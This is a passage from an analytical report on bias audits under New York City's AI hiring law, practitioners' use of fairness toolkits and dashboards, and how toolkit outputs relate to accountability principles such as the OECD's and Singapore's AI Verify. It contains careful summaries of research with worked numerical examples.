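Employers must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of their website. It must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, the number of people whose category is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The summary must stay up for at least six months after the tool's last use.

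Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. NYU Langone Health, which had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, objected that the wait would prolong staff shortages. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

Local Law 144 also doesn't require an employer to achieve any particular ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 3 of 12 Asian women (25%) score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.33. The law would let the employer publish this result and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, but someone would have to bring a case under them.

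### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no public collection of audits, so for *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), six researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. These contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position. The researchers released the combined data and their code.

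In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each set of comparisons separately, such as those by sex or by race, and found that 23% of the sets contained a low ratio. In 41% of those cases, a non-white group's rate was below four-fifths of the white group's. The others showed no clear pattern.

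An audit in the city's format has 23 ratios, many of them for small groups, and chance alone will often push one below 0.8, so the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools were biased. The remaining 47% haven't been shown to be fair either, because many of the audits had serious faults.

| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share |
|---|---|
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% of audits |
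| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% of audits |
| No indication of the job or position | 62% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Test data instead of historical data | 16% of reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9% of reports |

Some auditors reported ratios above 1 because they had chosen a different comparison group, for example by ignoring groups that made up less than 2% of the data. Such ratios should be impossible under the city's formula, which divides by the highest rate.

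Some of the test data had no connection with the tool. In at least one case the auditor used a random-number generator to produce applicants' scores. About half of every group will then score above the median, so the ratios will differ from 1 only by chance, however biased the real tool is. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Pooling data from several employers made it hard to tell whose hiring an audit described. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share results for HireVue's tools. That may comply with the law, but an applicant to JetBlue couldn't tell how much the figures reflected JetBlue's own decisions.

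Vendors and auditors still drew confident conclusions. One dashboard coloured every result green using only test data. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

### How much missing data could change

Auditors have to report how many people they left out because their race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues used that number to calculate how far the published ratios could be from the true ones. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* people are unknown, the group's selection rate must lie between:

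s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

If everyone whose group is unknown belongs to this group, its selection rate is lowest when the tool rejected all of them and highest when it selected all of them. Dividing each of these limits by the published selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

The city's example of an audit includes 250 people whose demographic category is unknown. The tool selected 170 of the 390 applicants known to be Black, or 44%. If all 250 unknown people were Black, that rate would be 27% (170 ÷ 640) if the tool selected none of them and 66% (420 ÷ 640) if it selected them all. White applicants have the highest selection rate, 52%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, compared with the published 0.84.

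Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that applicants of unknown race are divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else. Black applicants are 15% of those whose race is known, so about 38 of the 250 applicants of unknown race would be Black.

| Group in the city's example | Published ratio | If all 250 belong to the group | If the group has its proportional share |
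|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.17 | 0.89 to 1.08 |
| Black applicants | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
| Native American applicants | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 | 0.77 to 0.95 |

The result for women stays above 0.8 even in the worst case. Only 41 applicants are known to be Native American, and the missing data make their published ratio almost meaningless unless the milder assumption is true.

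Across the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone with unknown demographics belonged to the group in question. Under the milder assumption, the figure fell to 28%. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the first assumption is unlikely to hold. The second may also be wrong, since people who decline to state their race can differ from those who state it. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many ratios were actually below 0.8.

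The ranges could also be wider, because the calculation holds the other groups' rates fixed. If white applicants made up a proportional share of the unknown people and all of those white applicants were selected, the white rate would rise to 56%, and the lower limit for Black applicants in the last column would fall from 0.77 to 0.71.

Auditors could easily narrow these ranges by publishing how many of the people of unknown race the tool selected, which the law doesn't require. Suppose it selected 110 of the 250. The selection rate for Black people would be lowest if only the 140 rejected people in this group were Black (170 ÷ 530, or 32%) and highest if only the 110 selected people were (280 ÷ 500, or 56%). The range for the ratio would shrink from 0.51–1.27 to 0.62–1.08 without anyone having to disclose their race.

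### Employers that published nothing

Most employers studied in *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) posted no audit. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

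About 95% of these employers had no audit on their websites, but outsiders can't tell which of them broke the law and which weren't covered by it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They explain that an employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the tool doesn't carry enough weight in decisions to be covered. It may also be waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

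The law gives employers reasons not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and publishing a ratio below 0.8 gives a potential claimant evidence. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

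The published audits were mostly favourable, with only nine of their 386 ratios below 0.8. This is compatible with the 53% that Gerchick and colleagues found, because their figure is the share of audits with at least one low ratio. If nine in every 386 ratios were low and these were spread at random across audits, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one. Wright and colleagues suspect that selective publication makes hiring tools look fairer than they are. Their evidence fits that explanation but can't prove it, since nobody has the unpublished audits.

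The students' experience also casts doubt on whether applicants would use the audits to decide where to apply. They often couldn't find an audit or notice in the time allowed, after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. The reports they did find rarely explained what an impact ratio was. Even an applicant who understood the figures would have had no figures on human recruiters' decisions to compare them with.

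### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they reviewed 32 companies' published audits, in which city officials had found only one problem.

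The 17 potential violations are unproven, and one company may account for several of them. Still, the difference is too large to attribute to borderline cases. A plausible reason for it is that city staff had not used their own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and complaints were hard to make. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline were misrouted. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts audits under the law and so has an interest in how the city enforces it. Applicants also can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using, so a low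 number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The review therefore left out employers that had published nothing, which may include the worst offenders. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt's account of the Comptroller's findings, however, the department had that power and rarely used it.

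The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer complaint procedures, closer reviews of audits and more use of technical experts. It refused to research why complaints were so few, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, so employers that disclose nothing face little risk of enforcement.

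### What the law achieved and how to improve it

Before Local Law 144, outsiders could seldom see selection rates for commercial hiring software. They can now examine more than a hundred audits, including results for combinations of race and sex. Researchers could expose the random test data and the missing demographic information only because employers had to publish audit results.

The law may also have changed behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is that employers have to discuss what their tools do and whether they need them. But if an employer goes back to human screening, applicants may face less bias or more, and the law provides no way to find out.

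Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws.

| Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Audits are scattered across websites | A public collection run by the enforcement agency, and a standard web address |
| New audits replace old ones | Keep every past audit available |
| Formats vary and basic facts are missing | A standard, machine-readable format with the tool's version and dates |
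| Audits cover only race and sex | Include other characteristics, such as age and disability |
| Auditors see too little of the system | Give them greater access |
| Many applicants' race or sex is unknown | Publish ranges, and results for the unknown group |
| Medians and pooling obscure actual use | Explain the data, and measure gaps across the whole range of scores |
| Auditors invent their own verdicts | Publish guidelines for reaching one |
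| Nobody is visibly responsible | Name who reviews the results and how the employer acts on them |
| The law has few consequences | Require employers to register an audit before using a tool, and enforce this visibly |

Registration would do the most to address employers that publish nothing, but only if the law also covered more tools. Otherwise, an employer could still decide that the law didn't apply to its software. Wright and colleagues would define the covered tools by what they do, such as scoring or ranking applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result.

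They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even if the figure is "fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". Employers could then no longer comply by publishing a ratio of 0.33. But they would also have a stronger reason to pool their data or hide a bad result, so a minimum would work better as a trigger for investigation, combined with a rule that each employer report its own figures.

The law's supporters also expected the risk of federal enforcement to push employers towards fairer tools, and that pressure has weakened since 2025. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. Comparing the tools' decisions with human decisions about similar people would fill the largest gap in the published audits.

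## How practitioners use the toolkits

New York's audits are public, but companies seldom publish their internal bias checks. To learn how people use toolkits at work, researchers have interviewed developers, watched them solve practice problems, read public code and tested how well users understand the results. Most of these studies are small, and very few compare people with and without a toolkit.

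### Watching people work

In 2021 Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jat Singh used focus groups, interviews and a survey to compare six open-source toolkits with what practitioners said they needed, and found gaps. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) reports that studies from this period also listed ways to improve toolkits, including making them compatible with more kinds of model, guiding users through a whole project, helping them talk to colleagues from other fields and making the toolkits easier to learn.

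*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* reports on a survey and on sessions in which 11 practitioners thought aloud while working with a toolkit. Participants made several mistakes that would produce no error message. They copied example code, which also copies its settings. In Aequitas' sample file, for example, those settings include a short list of metrics that the invented employer's system passes.

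Participants also changed the problem to fit the software. For example, if an employer ranks applicants but the toolkit requires yes-or-no outcomes, an analyst might recode the ranking as "top half" and "bottom half". The analyst would then miss a group that the system keeps placing near the bottom of the top half.

Some participants dropped sex from the model's inputs, which doesn't by itself make a model fair. If sex is also removed from the test data, nobody can compare the model's results for women and men.

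The study had eleven participants, so it can show that these mistakes happen but not how often. The participants did recognise how little they knew about their model's subject area, and wanted help from experts in it.

### The checkbox argument

Critics of toolkits fear a "checkbox culture", in which a team runs the software, records that it has dealt with fairness and gives it no more thought. In spring 2022, Balayn and colleagues looked for this among 30 practitioners from research and industry. Ten had no practical experience of fairness work. These ten planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, took a tutorial on Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, and then did a similar task about the use of medical services. The other 20 already knew one of the two toolkits and did only the hospital task.

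Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards, they discussed how their models' outputs might be unfair and how fairness metrics conflicted with each other and with accuracy. One newcomer could imagine running a quick check at work and finding a problem they hadn't thought of.

However, 6 of the 10 newcomers took the toolkit at face value, as did 4 of the 9 people with some experience and 2 of the 11 with a lot. They ran every available metric without considering what it meant, and called a model satisfactory once it reached values they had often picked arbitrarily.

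Neither study reports that beginners choose whichever metric the software displays first. Running every metric only postpones the choice. The hypothetical employer would get a mix of passes and failures, and its analyst would still have to decide which ones mattered.

Experience seems to help, but the groups are small, and chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as that between 6 of 10 and 2 of 11 about 8% of the time. The kind of experience may matter more than the amount. All ten participants who had discussed the subject with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the case. Half of those who had learned about the metrics mainly from code looked at every metric without considering what the metrics meant. None of the four participants who had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits mentioned any harm during the interview.

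The study can't separate the effect of the toolkit from that of the tutorial and the interviewer. Some newcomers said the conversation had made them more aware than the software had. The participants were also unpaid volunteers, some recruited through the toolkits' own chat channels. They were probably more interested in fairness than most developers, so the checkbox habit may be more common among other developers.

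### What public code shows

Practitioners may work differently when nobody is interviewing them. In *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues searched GitHub in March 2025 for code that imports any of seven toolkits, including Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas. They found 1,096 candidate repositories and sorted them by hand.

About half of the repositories were for reproducing research papers (25.1%) or for teaching and other academic purposes (23.6%). Only 31, or 2.8%, seemed to be practical machine-learning projects. Removing copies, and projects that mentioned a toolkit only in documentation or sample code, left 20. (Das and colleagues, who searched for more libraries and applied different rules, ended up with 60 practical projects.)

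In the latest version of the 20 projects' code, 99 of the 106 calls to a toolkit measured or charted bias, and only seven tried to reduce it. Mitigation code appeared in four projects. Developers typically added it a year or two after the measurement code, and it lasted a median of 140 days, compared with about 620 for measurement code. Cannavale and colleagues call the pattern "set-and-forget" because developers rarely changed a measurement after adding it.

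That description goes further than the evidence. Nineteen of the 20 projects had two stars or fewer, which GitHub users give to bookmark or endorse a project. Ten began between September and December 2024 and had stopped by 17 December. Those dates look like a university term, and two of the ten have a course code in their names. When students abandon a project, its fairness checks stay unchanged along with the rest of the code. KServe, a platform for running models, has more than 4,000 stars and is the only project with a recorded history longer than 620 days, so that median can't describe a typical project.

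The shortage of mitigation code isn't necessarily bad either. A team that finds a gap may collect better data, change its cut-off or drop the model, none of which requires a toolkit's algorithm. The search also couldn't detect fairness checks that developers wrote themselves, or anything in private code.

A more worrying result is that developers seldom explained why they chose a metric or threshold in the notes they attach to each change, so a later contributor can't tell whether anyone thought about the choice.

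Researchers disagree about how widely toolkits are used. *Bita* (2025), which presents a conversational assistant for fairness testing, describes adoption of earlier tools as limited and attributes this to poor fit with users' needs and working methods. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025 and concludes that companies are increasingly adopting toolkits, guidelines and similar aids. Both could be right if adoption is growing from a low level. Public code is unreliable evidence of what happens inside companies.

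### Accuracy as a stand-in for fairness

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Among other things, they asked how participants checked whether a system met its fairness requirements.

| How they checked | Participants |
|---|---|
| Fairness metrics, such as demographic parity or equalised odds | 3 |
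| General performance measures, such as accuracy | 11 |
| Limited checks or none | 12 |

(The categories overlap slightly, since at least two people appear in more than one.)

Accuracy is a poor substitute for a fairness metric. The hypothetical employer's system classifies 80% of the applicants in each group correctly. If it rejected everybody in Group B, it would still be correct for 70% of them, because 700 of the 1,000 are unqualified. Its overall accuracy would fall only from 80% to 75%, and a team that monitored only accuracy might mistake that for an ordinary dip in performance.

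One participant's team rephrased the questions it asked a chatbot many times, then picked the versions in which sensitive attributes affected the chatbot's answers least. This is a sensible way to choose the wording of instructions for a live system, but if the team reports results from the same questions, it has selected a test that the chatbot passes.

Eleven of the 26 participants used no specific technique to promote fairness, and ten had no official record of their fairness requirements. One said their team communicated everything through internal meetings.

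These figures don't measure how common toolkits are. The interviewees weren't a random sample, and some worked on systems for remote sensing or wireless communication, where there may be no decisions about people to compare. The interviews are more useful for understanding practitioners' reasons.

### Time, authority and data

Most of the participants who discussed priorities ranked fairness below performance, deadlines or the features a client had ordered. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another had never faced a trade-off, because nobody had made fairness a requirement. A third participant would deliver on time and tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. A few said they would extend the deadline instead.

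Developers also lack authority. Balayn and colleagues' participants could point out harms, but whoever had commissioned the model decided whether to use it. Very few said that their employer had made anyone clearly responsible for fairness. Some thought the job belonged to developers, who know the system best, and others thought it belonged to managers or an ethics committee. Several did fairness work as volunteers within their own companies. One participant worried that altering a model's outputs to close a gap could look to outsiders like adding bias.

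The third obstacle is data. Twelve of the people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed described problems such as unbalanced, messy or missing records. Boufaied and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues, who interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. It found that researchers were concentrating on algorithms to remove bias, while practitioners were more concerned with collecting data and with auditing when they had little demographic information. Privacy law can make that information scarcer.

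Better software would do little to remove these obstacles. Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference between users of Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 in how they thought about harms, which suggests that training and workplace matter more than the choice of toolkit. *From Expectation to Habit* (2024) examined adoption using technology acceptance theory, a theory of why people take up new software. According to Cannavale and colleagues' summary, the study points to a key role for managers.

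### HR staff and job seekers try a dashboard

The people who know most about hiring, or have most at stake in it, usually can't write code. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built them a dashboard called FairAware for examining a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers, and tested whether they could use it. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and planted biases by age, gender and language fluency, so they knew which biases users should find.

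FairAware shows four metrics for each group: its selection rate compared with the average, its impact ratio, a consistency score and an attribute-flip test. It combines them into an overall score, using weights that the user can change. The participants were 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers, recruited online. Sessions lasted about 70 minutes, including about 17 minutes of tasks with the dashboard.

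In the first task, participants chose a characteristic and named the group that fared worst. Forty-two of the 70 (60%) answered correctly. Fourteen gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. The HR employees did no better than the job seekers.

Participants also answered nine questions about the metrics and the overall score, before and after the tasks. The median result rose from 39.6% to 43.2%, a small but statistically significant improvement (P = 0.041). Time spent on the tasks predicted whether participants found the worst-off group, but their results on the questions did not. This is probably because the dashboard displays the lowest-scoring groups prominently, so a user can point to one without knowing what the score means.

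Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match, their ratings of their own understanding correlated at 0.51 with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics, but at only 0.26 with their results on the questions. Seven people named the page on the causes of bias as the most helpful, yet only two of them used it for the task about causes. That page charts correlations between characteristics, so even someone who reads it correctly can't tell from it what caused a gap.

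Specialists can get the metrics wrong too. Verheyden and colleagues write in their discussion that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, but by their own definition a low ratio should cause concern.

Participants took the "before" test after a tutorial, so the gain in their test results leaves out whatever the tutorial taught them. They then answered the same questions again, and repetition alone can raise results. Questions touching on FairAware's own overall score carried 72% of the marks, so a result of 43% isn't a direct measure of how well someone understood impact ratios.

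The study also had no comparison group. Another 70 people given a plain table of selection rates might have found the worst-off group just as often. The candidates were invented, so the participants' answers did not affect anyone's job.

### Whether toolkits narrow attention

The experienced participants in Balayn and colleagues' study were divided about toolkits. More than half voiced concerns, for example that toolkits limit critical thinking to what the software can measure. One said that fairness is "just a small checkbox" for many companies. The behavior of the newcomers who accepted every metric without question, and of the practitioners who reshaped a problem to suit the software, supports these concerns.

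There is little evidence, however, that people would have looked further without the toolkits, as the claim that toolkits narrow attention implies. The newcomers had not been thinking about fairness before the tutorial. Balayn and colleagues also saw no effect, good or bad, on whether participants considered harms beyond unfair outputs or asked whether anyone should build the model at all. When the people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed did not use a fairness metric, they usually measured accuracy or nothing.

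Some experienced users also valued toolkits as a way to explain fairness to business colleagues who can't code. At the invented employer, a junior analyst who reports that the screening system selects 50% of Group A and 38% of Group B is harder to ignore than one who only feels uneasy about it. Managers would have to explain the difference or dismiss it on the record.

Toolkits seem more dangerous when they falsely reassure people than when they narrow people's attention. If the same analyst reports only that the error rates are equal, managers may conclude that the system is fair and never ask who gets into the apprenticeship. On present evidence, toolkits encourage discussion of fairness more than they suppress it, but someone with authority still has to respond when staff raise a problem.

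### What researchers have tested

Researchers have documented the problems much better than the remedies. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI in general, not only fairness. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 surveys, 26 workshops and only two controlled experiments. The evidence is also geographically narrow, since 130 of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included any from Asia.

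| Change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A tutorial on a toolkit | Ten newcomers discussed fairness more afterwards, but the interviewer's questions may explain part of the change |
| A dashboard for non-specialists | 42 of 70 people found the worst-off group, with no comparison group |
| Warnings inside the software | Fairlearn has some, but Balayn and colleagues report that users don't always seem to consider them |
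| Discussion with researchers and other disciplines | People who had done this were more critical, but nobody has shown that the discussions were the cause |
| Short questions in the software to check understanding | Verheyden and colleagues propose them |
| Automatic fairness checks whenever a model changes | Cannavale and colleagues propose them |
| Dedicated time, incentives and clear responsibility | Balayn and colleagues propose them on the basis of their interviews |

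Automatic checks would help most with the problem Cannavale and colleagues describe, in which a team measures bias once and never again. But the checks would also keep using a badly chosen metric unless someone periodically reviewed the choice.

Verheyden and colleagues also suggest that when a group decides how to weigh the metrics, members who understand them better should have more influence. This would stop people who confidently misread the metrics from steering the group. It could also leave the people whom the system affects most with little say, since a rejected applicant can know how the rejection harmed her without understanding a consistency score. It would be fairer to use the questions to find out who needs a better explanation before the group decides.

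The workplace changes are the hardest to test, and probably the most important. A large company could run a trial by giving some teams a toolkit and others the same toolkit plus a manager who must answer every finding in writing. If researchers planted a known gap in each team's data, as Verheyden and colleagues did, they could count how many teams found it and how many acted on it.

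## Comparing toolkit output with accountability, transparency and human values

Governments have published AI principles that cover accountability, transparency, fairness and respect for human values. Companies can use toolkit results to argue that they follow these principles. The strength of that argument depends on what evidence would show compliance and how much of it a toolkit can produce.

### What the principles require

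The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024) calls on everyone who develops or runs AI to respect human rights and democratic values, including non-discrimination, dignity, autonomy, privacy and social justice. They should also explain in plain language what led to a decision, "where feasible and useful", and give people harmed by the decision enough information to challenge it. The G20 based its AI principles on the Recommendation.

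According to the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, accountable organisations can explain the reasons for their decisions and, after a bad outcome, act to get a better outcome in future. They might show this with records of key decisions, or with an audit where one is justified. The OECD also publishes due diligence guidance to help companies manage AI risks. All its members, 17 partner governments and the EU back this guidance.

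The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which it is now revising. They include "accountable and transparent" and "fair with harmful bias managed". The word "managed" means somebody has to decide how much bias is tolerable.

*Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, sets out seven requirements. The accountability requirement includes redress for people a system harms. It also advises developers not to proceed with a system in its current form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off.

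| Principle | Evidence that an organisation meets it | What a toolkit supplies | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A named person answers for the system, keeps records of the main decisions and corrects harm | A dated result that others can repeat and ask about | Who must respond, by when, and what happens if they don't |
| Transparency | People know that software judged them, understand why and can challenge the result | Rates for each group and, in some packages, the factors behind a score | Notice, reasons in plain language, access to one's own file and an appeal |
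| Fairness | The organisation can defend its definition of fairness and has no unjustified gaps | Gaps in whichever metrics the user chose | Reasons for choosing the metric, reliable outcomes and any justification for a gap |
| Human values | The organisation respects rights and dignity, and has considered whether to use the system at all | Gaps in who receives a benefit or penalty | Privacy, consultation, human oversight and a comparison with alternatives |

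Suppose the invented employer's system gives an applicant from Group B a score of 0.20 and rejects her. The toolkit can show her that the system shortlists 38% of her group and 50% of Group A. But it can't identify the manager who accepted that gap, because the data don't record who did. Even an impact ratio of 1.00 would not explain her rejection or let her correct a mistake in her file. No ratio could settle whether the employer should use software to score applicants at all.

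### Explaining one person's score

Some packages try to explain individual scores. A common method, Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP), takes the difference between a person's score and the average score and divides it among the facts about that person. Suppose the employer's model uses only two facts, and the rejected applicant has no trade certificate and two years' experience.

| What the method assumes is known about her | Expected score |
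|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| No certificate | 0.24 |
| Two years' experience | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.20 |

Learning that she has no certificate lowers the expected score by 0.16 if it comes before learning about her experience, and by 0.14 if it comes after. SHAP averages these two values, so the missing certificate accounts for −0.15. The same calculation gives −0.05 for her experience, and together they add up to the whole drop from 0.40 to 0.20.

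The applicant now knows that the certificate mattered most. But the calculation can't show whether the employer's record is correct, or whether it is fair to count a certificate that Group A had more chance to earn. SHAP only describes how the model arrived at the score, so the employer still has to justify using the model.

### What an outside tester can find out

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least "black-box" access, meaning they can submit cases of their choice and see the results, but not how the system works inside. If changing a case changes the result, the auditor can attribute the difference to the system. The same test still works after the developer rebuilds the model, and the auditor can run it before anyone uses the system on real people.

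Cen and Alur acknowledge that such tests can't reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice, and may not provide everything a person needs to seek a legal remedy. An auditor could show that the employer's system favours certificate holders without learning whether managers knew that Group A had most of the apprenticeships. The auditor would need emails, minutes or interviews to find that out.

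### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify combines software tests with a long checklist about how an organisation works. The country's digital media and data protection authorities launched it in May 2022. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, an update in May 2025 extended it to generative AI.

AI Verify has 11 principles. The report templates in the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* contain process checks for all 11 but technical tests for only three. The examples below are from the 2025 framework, except those for safety and security, which are from a 2023 sample report.

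| Principle | Technical test | Example of a process check |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | – | Tell people which factors led to a decision |
| Explainability | How much each factor affects predictions | Record the reasons for choosing a model that is harder to explain |
| Repeatability and reproducibility | – | Track the code, settings and data behind each version |
| Safety | – | Assess the likelihood and severity of harm |
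| Security | – | Assess security risks at the start of development |
| Robustness | Accuracy before and after altering the data | Decide which changes to the system require a new review |
| Fairness | Differences in error rates between groups | Consult affected communities about the definition of fairness, where feasible |
| Data governance | – | Record where the data came from and who labelled them |
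| Accountability | – | Set out staff roles and ways for people to seek recourse |
| Human agency and oversight | – | Use reviewers who did not train or deploy the model |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | – | Assess the effects on jobs, skills and the environment |

For fairness, the 2025 framework has two technical tests and nine documentary checks. In one test, the system's owner chooses the metrics and measures how error rates differ between groups. The other, for generative AI, uses prompts that might draw out toxic or otherwise harmful answers. The documentary checks include recording how the owner chose the metrics, perhaps with a fairness tree such as Aequitas's.

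The process checks cover much that a metric can't. One accountability check is an impact assessment that compares AI with non-AI alternatives, which comes close to the question of whether the system should exist. But a "yes" means only that the company has documents showing it carried out the check. An employer might be able to answer "yes" to the consultation check with the minutes of one short meeting, even if it ignored everything the applicants said.

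### A completed report with unmet principles

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) describes an invented company's model for predicting who will default on a loan. The summary page lists all three technical tests as "successfully run". The company answered "yes" to 32 of the 85 process checks, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24.

"Successfully run" means that the software finished the test. In the robustness test, the model was right 50% of the time, no better than tossing a coin, and its accuracy fell to 26% when the software altered the data. The fairness test covered gender but not race, although the model used both to make predictions. The gaps on the two chosen metrics were between 0.6 and 4 percentage points, and the company had to decide whether they were acceptable. But it had not fully implemented a strategy for choosing fairness metrics, or fully established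 clear staff roles or independent oversight.

These figures are made up, so they aren't evidence about real lenders, but they show that a company can complete every technical test while failing to meet several of the principles. A careful reader of the report would notice this from the "no" answers, which a customer who saw only the phrase "tested with AI Verify" would not see.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) makes clear that the toolkit sets no ethical standard and gives no pass or fail. That seems right for software used in many industries, since a four-point gap may be trivial in advertising but serious in prison sentencing. But companies then judge their own results unless a client or regulator sets a limit.

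### Faulty measures in official tools

Governments can also recommend measures that don't suit the task. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reviewed official AI governance tools ranging from questionnaires to software. Most came from governments and international organisations. Kaye and Dixon compared the tools with research on fairness and explainability published between 2017 and 2023, and interviewed experts.

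In a review of 18 tools, seven (more than 38%) mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised: the four-fifths rule and the explanation methods SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to cases close to the one it is explaining. At least 12 items in the OECD's online catalogue of tools also featured measures of this kind.

A mention was enough for a tool to count towards the 38%, so the figure is not the share of tools that give wrong answers. The sample was also too small to represent all official tools. Still, a government's recommendation gives a measure authority, and officials may adopt it without reading the research that criticises it. SHAP is one of the explanation methods in AI Verify, which Kaye and Dixon included in their survey. SHAP can usefully show which facts affected a score, as in the example of the certificate, but it doesn't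 show that the decision was justified.

The main objection to exporting the four-fifths rule is that it came from US employment law. Kaye told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the rule was spreading as "an easy automated way to measure for disparate impact". Singapore's financial regulator, for example, mentions a tool that refers to the rule in its method for assessing fairness, though the researchers didn't know how much the rule affected the tool's results.

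A US employer can contest a selection-rate ratio below 0.8, but a bank elsewhere that copies the threshold into its loan software does so without the accompanying legal safeguards. Kaye and Dixon want tool publishers to document what each measure is for, test it and keep reviewing it. That would help a buyer more than a longer catalogue.

### What toolkits leave to their users

Even a sound measure is useful only if people can act on it. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, read the materials of 27 AI ethics toolkits to study how they described ethics, who should do the work and what it involved. The researchers found 57 candidates by searching earlier research and Google in 2021, then chose a varied set that practitioners seemed to use. The set included Fairlearn, Google's What-If Tool and Deon, as well as guides and card sets for group discussions. Technology companies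 had helped produce 16 of the 27.

Most of the toolkits treated ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists, even when their materials described fairness as a social problem too. Many advised teams to consult people a system might harm, but few explained how to find those people or what to do if managers ignored them. One exception was the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which gives community groups questions to ask policymakers and suppliers.

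Wong and colleagues chose their sample for variety, so their study can't establish how common these omissions are. They also studied what the toolkits contain rather than how people use them, and a company may have its own procedures for consultation and complaints. But the omissions are consistent with other studies in which practitioners said they lacked authority.

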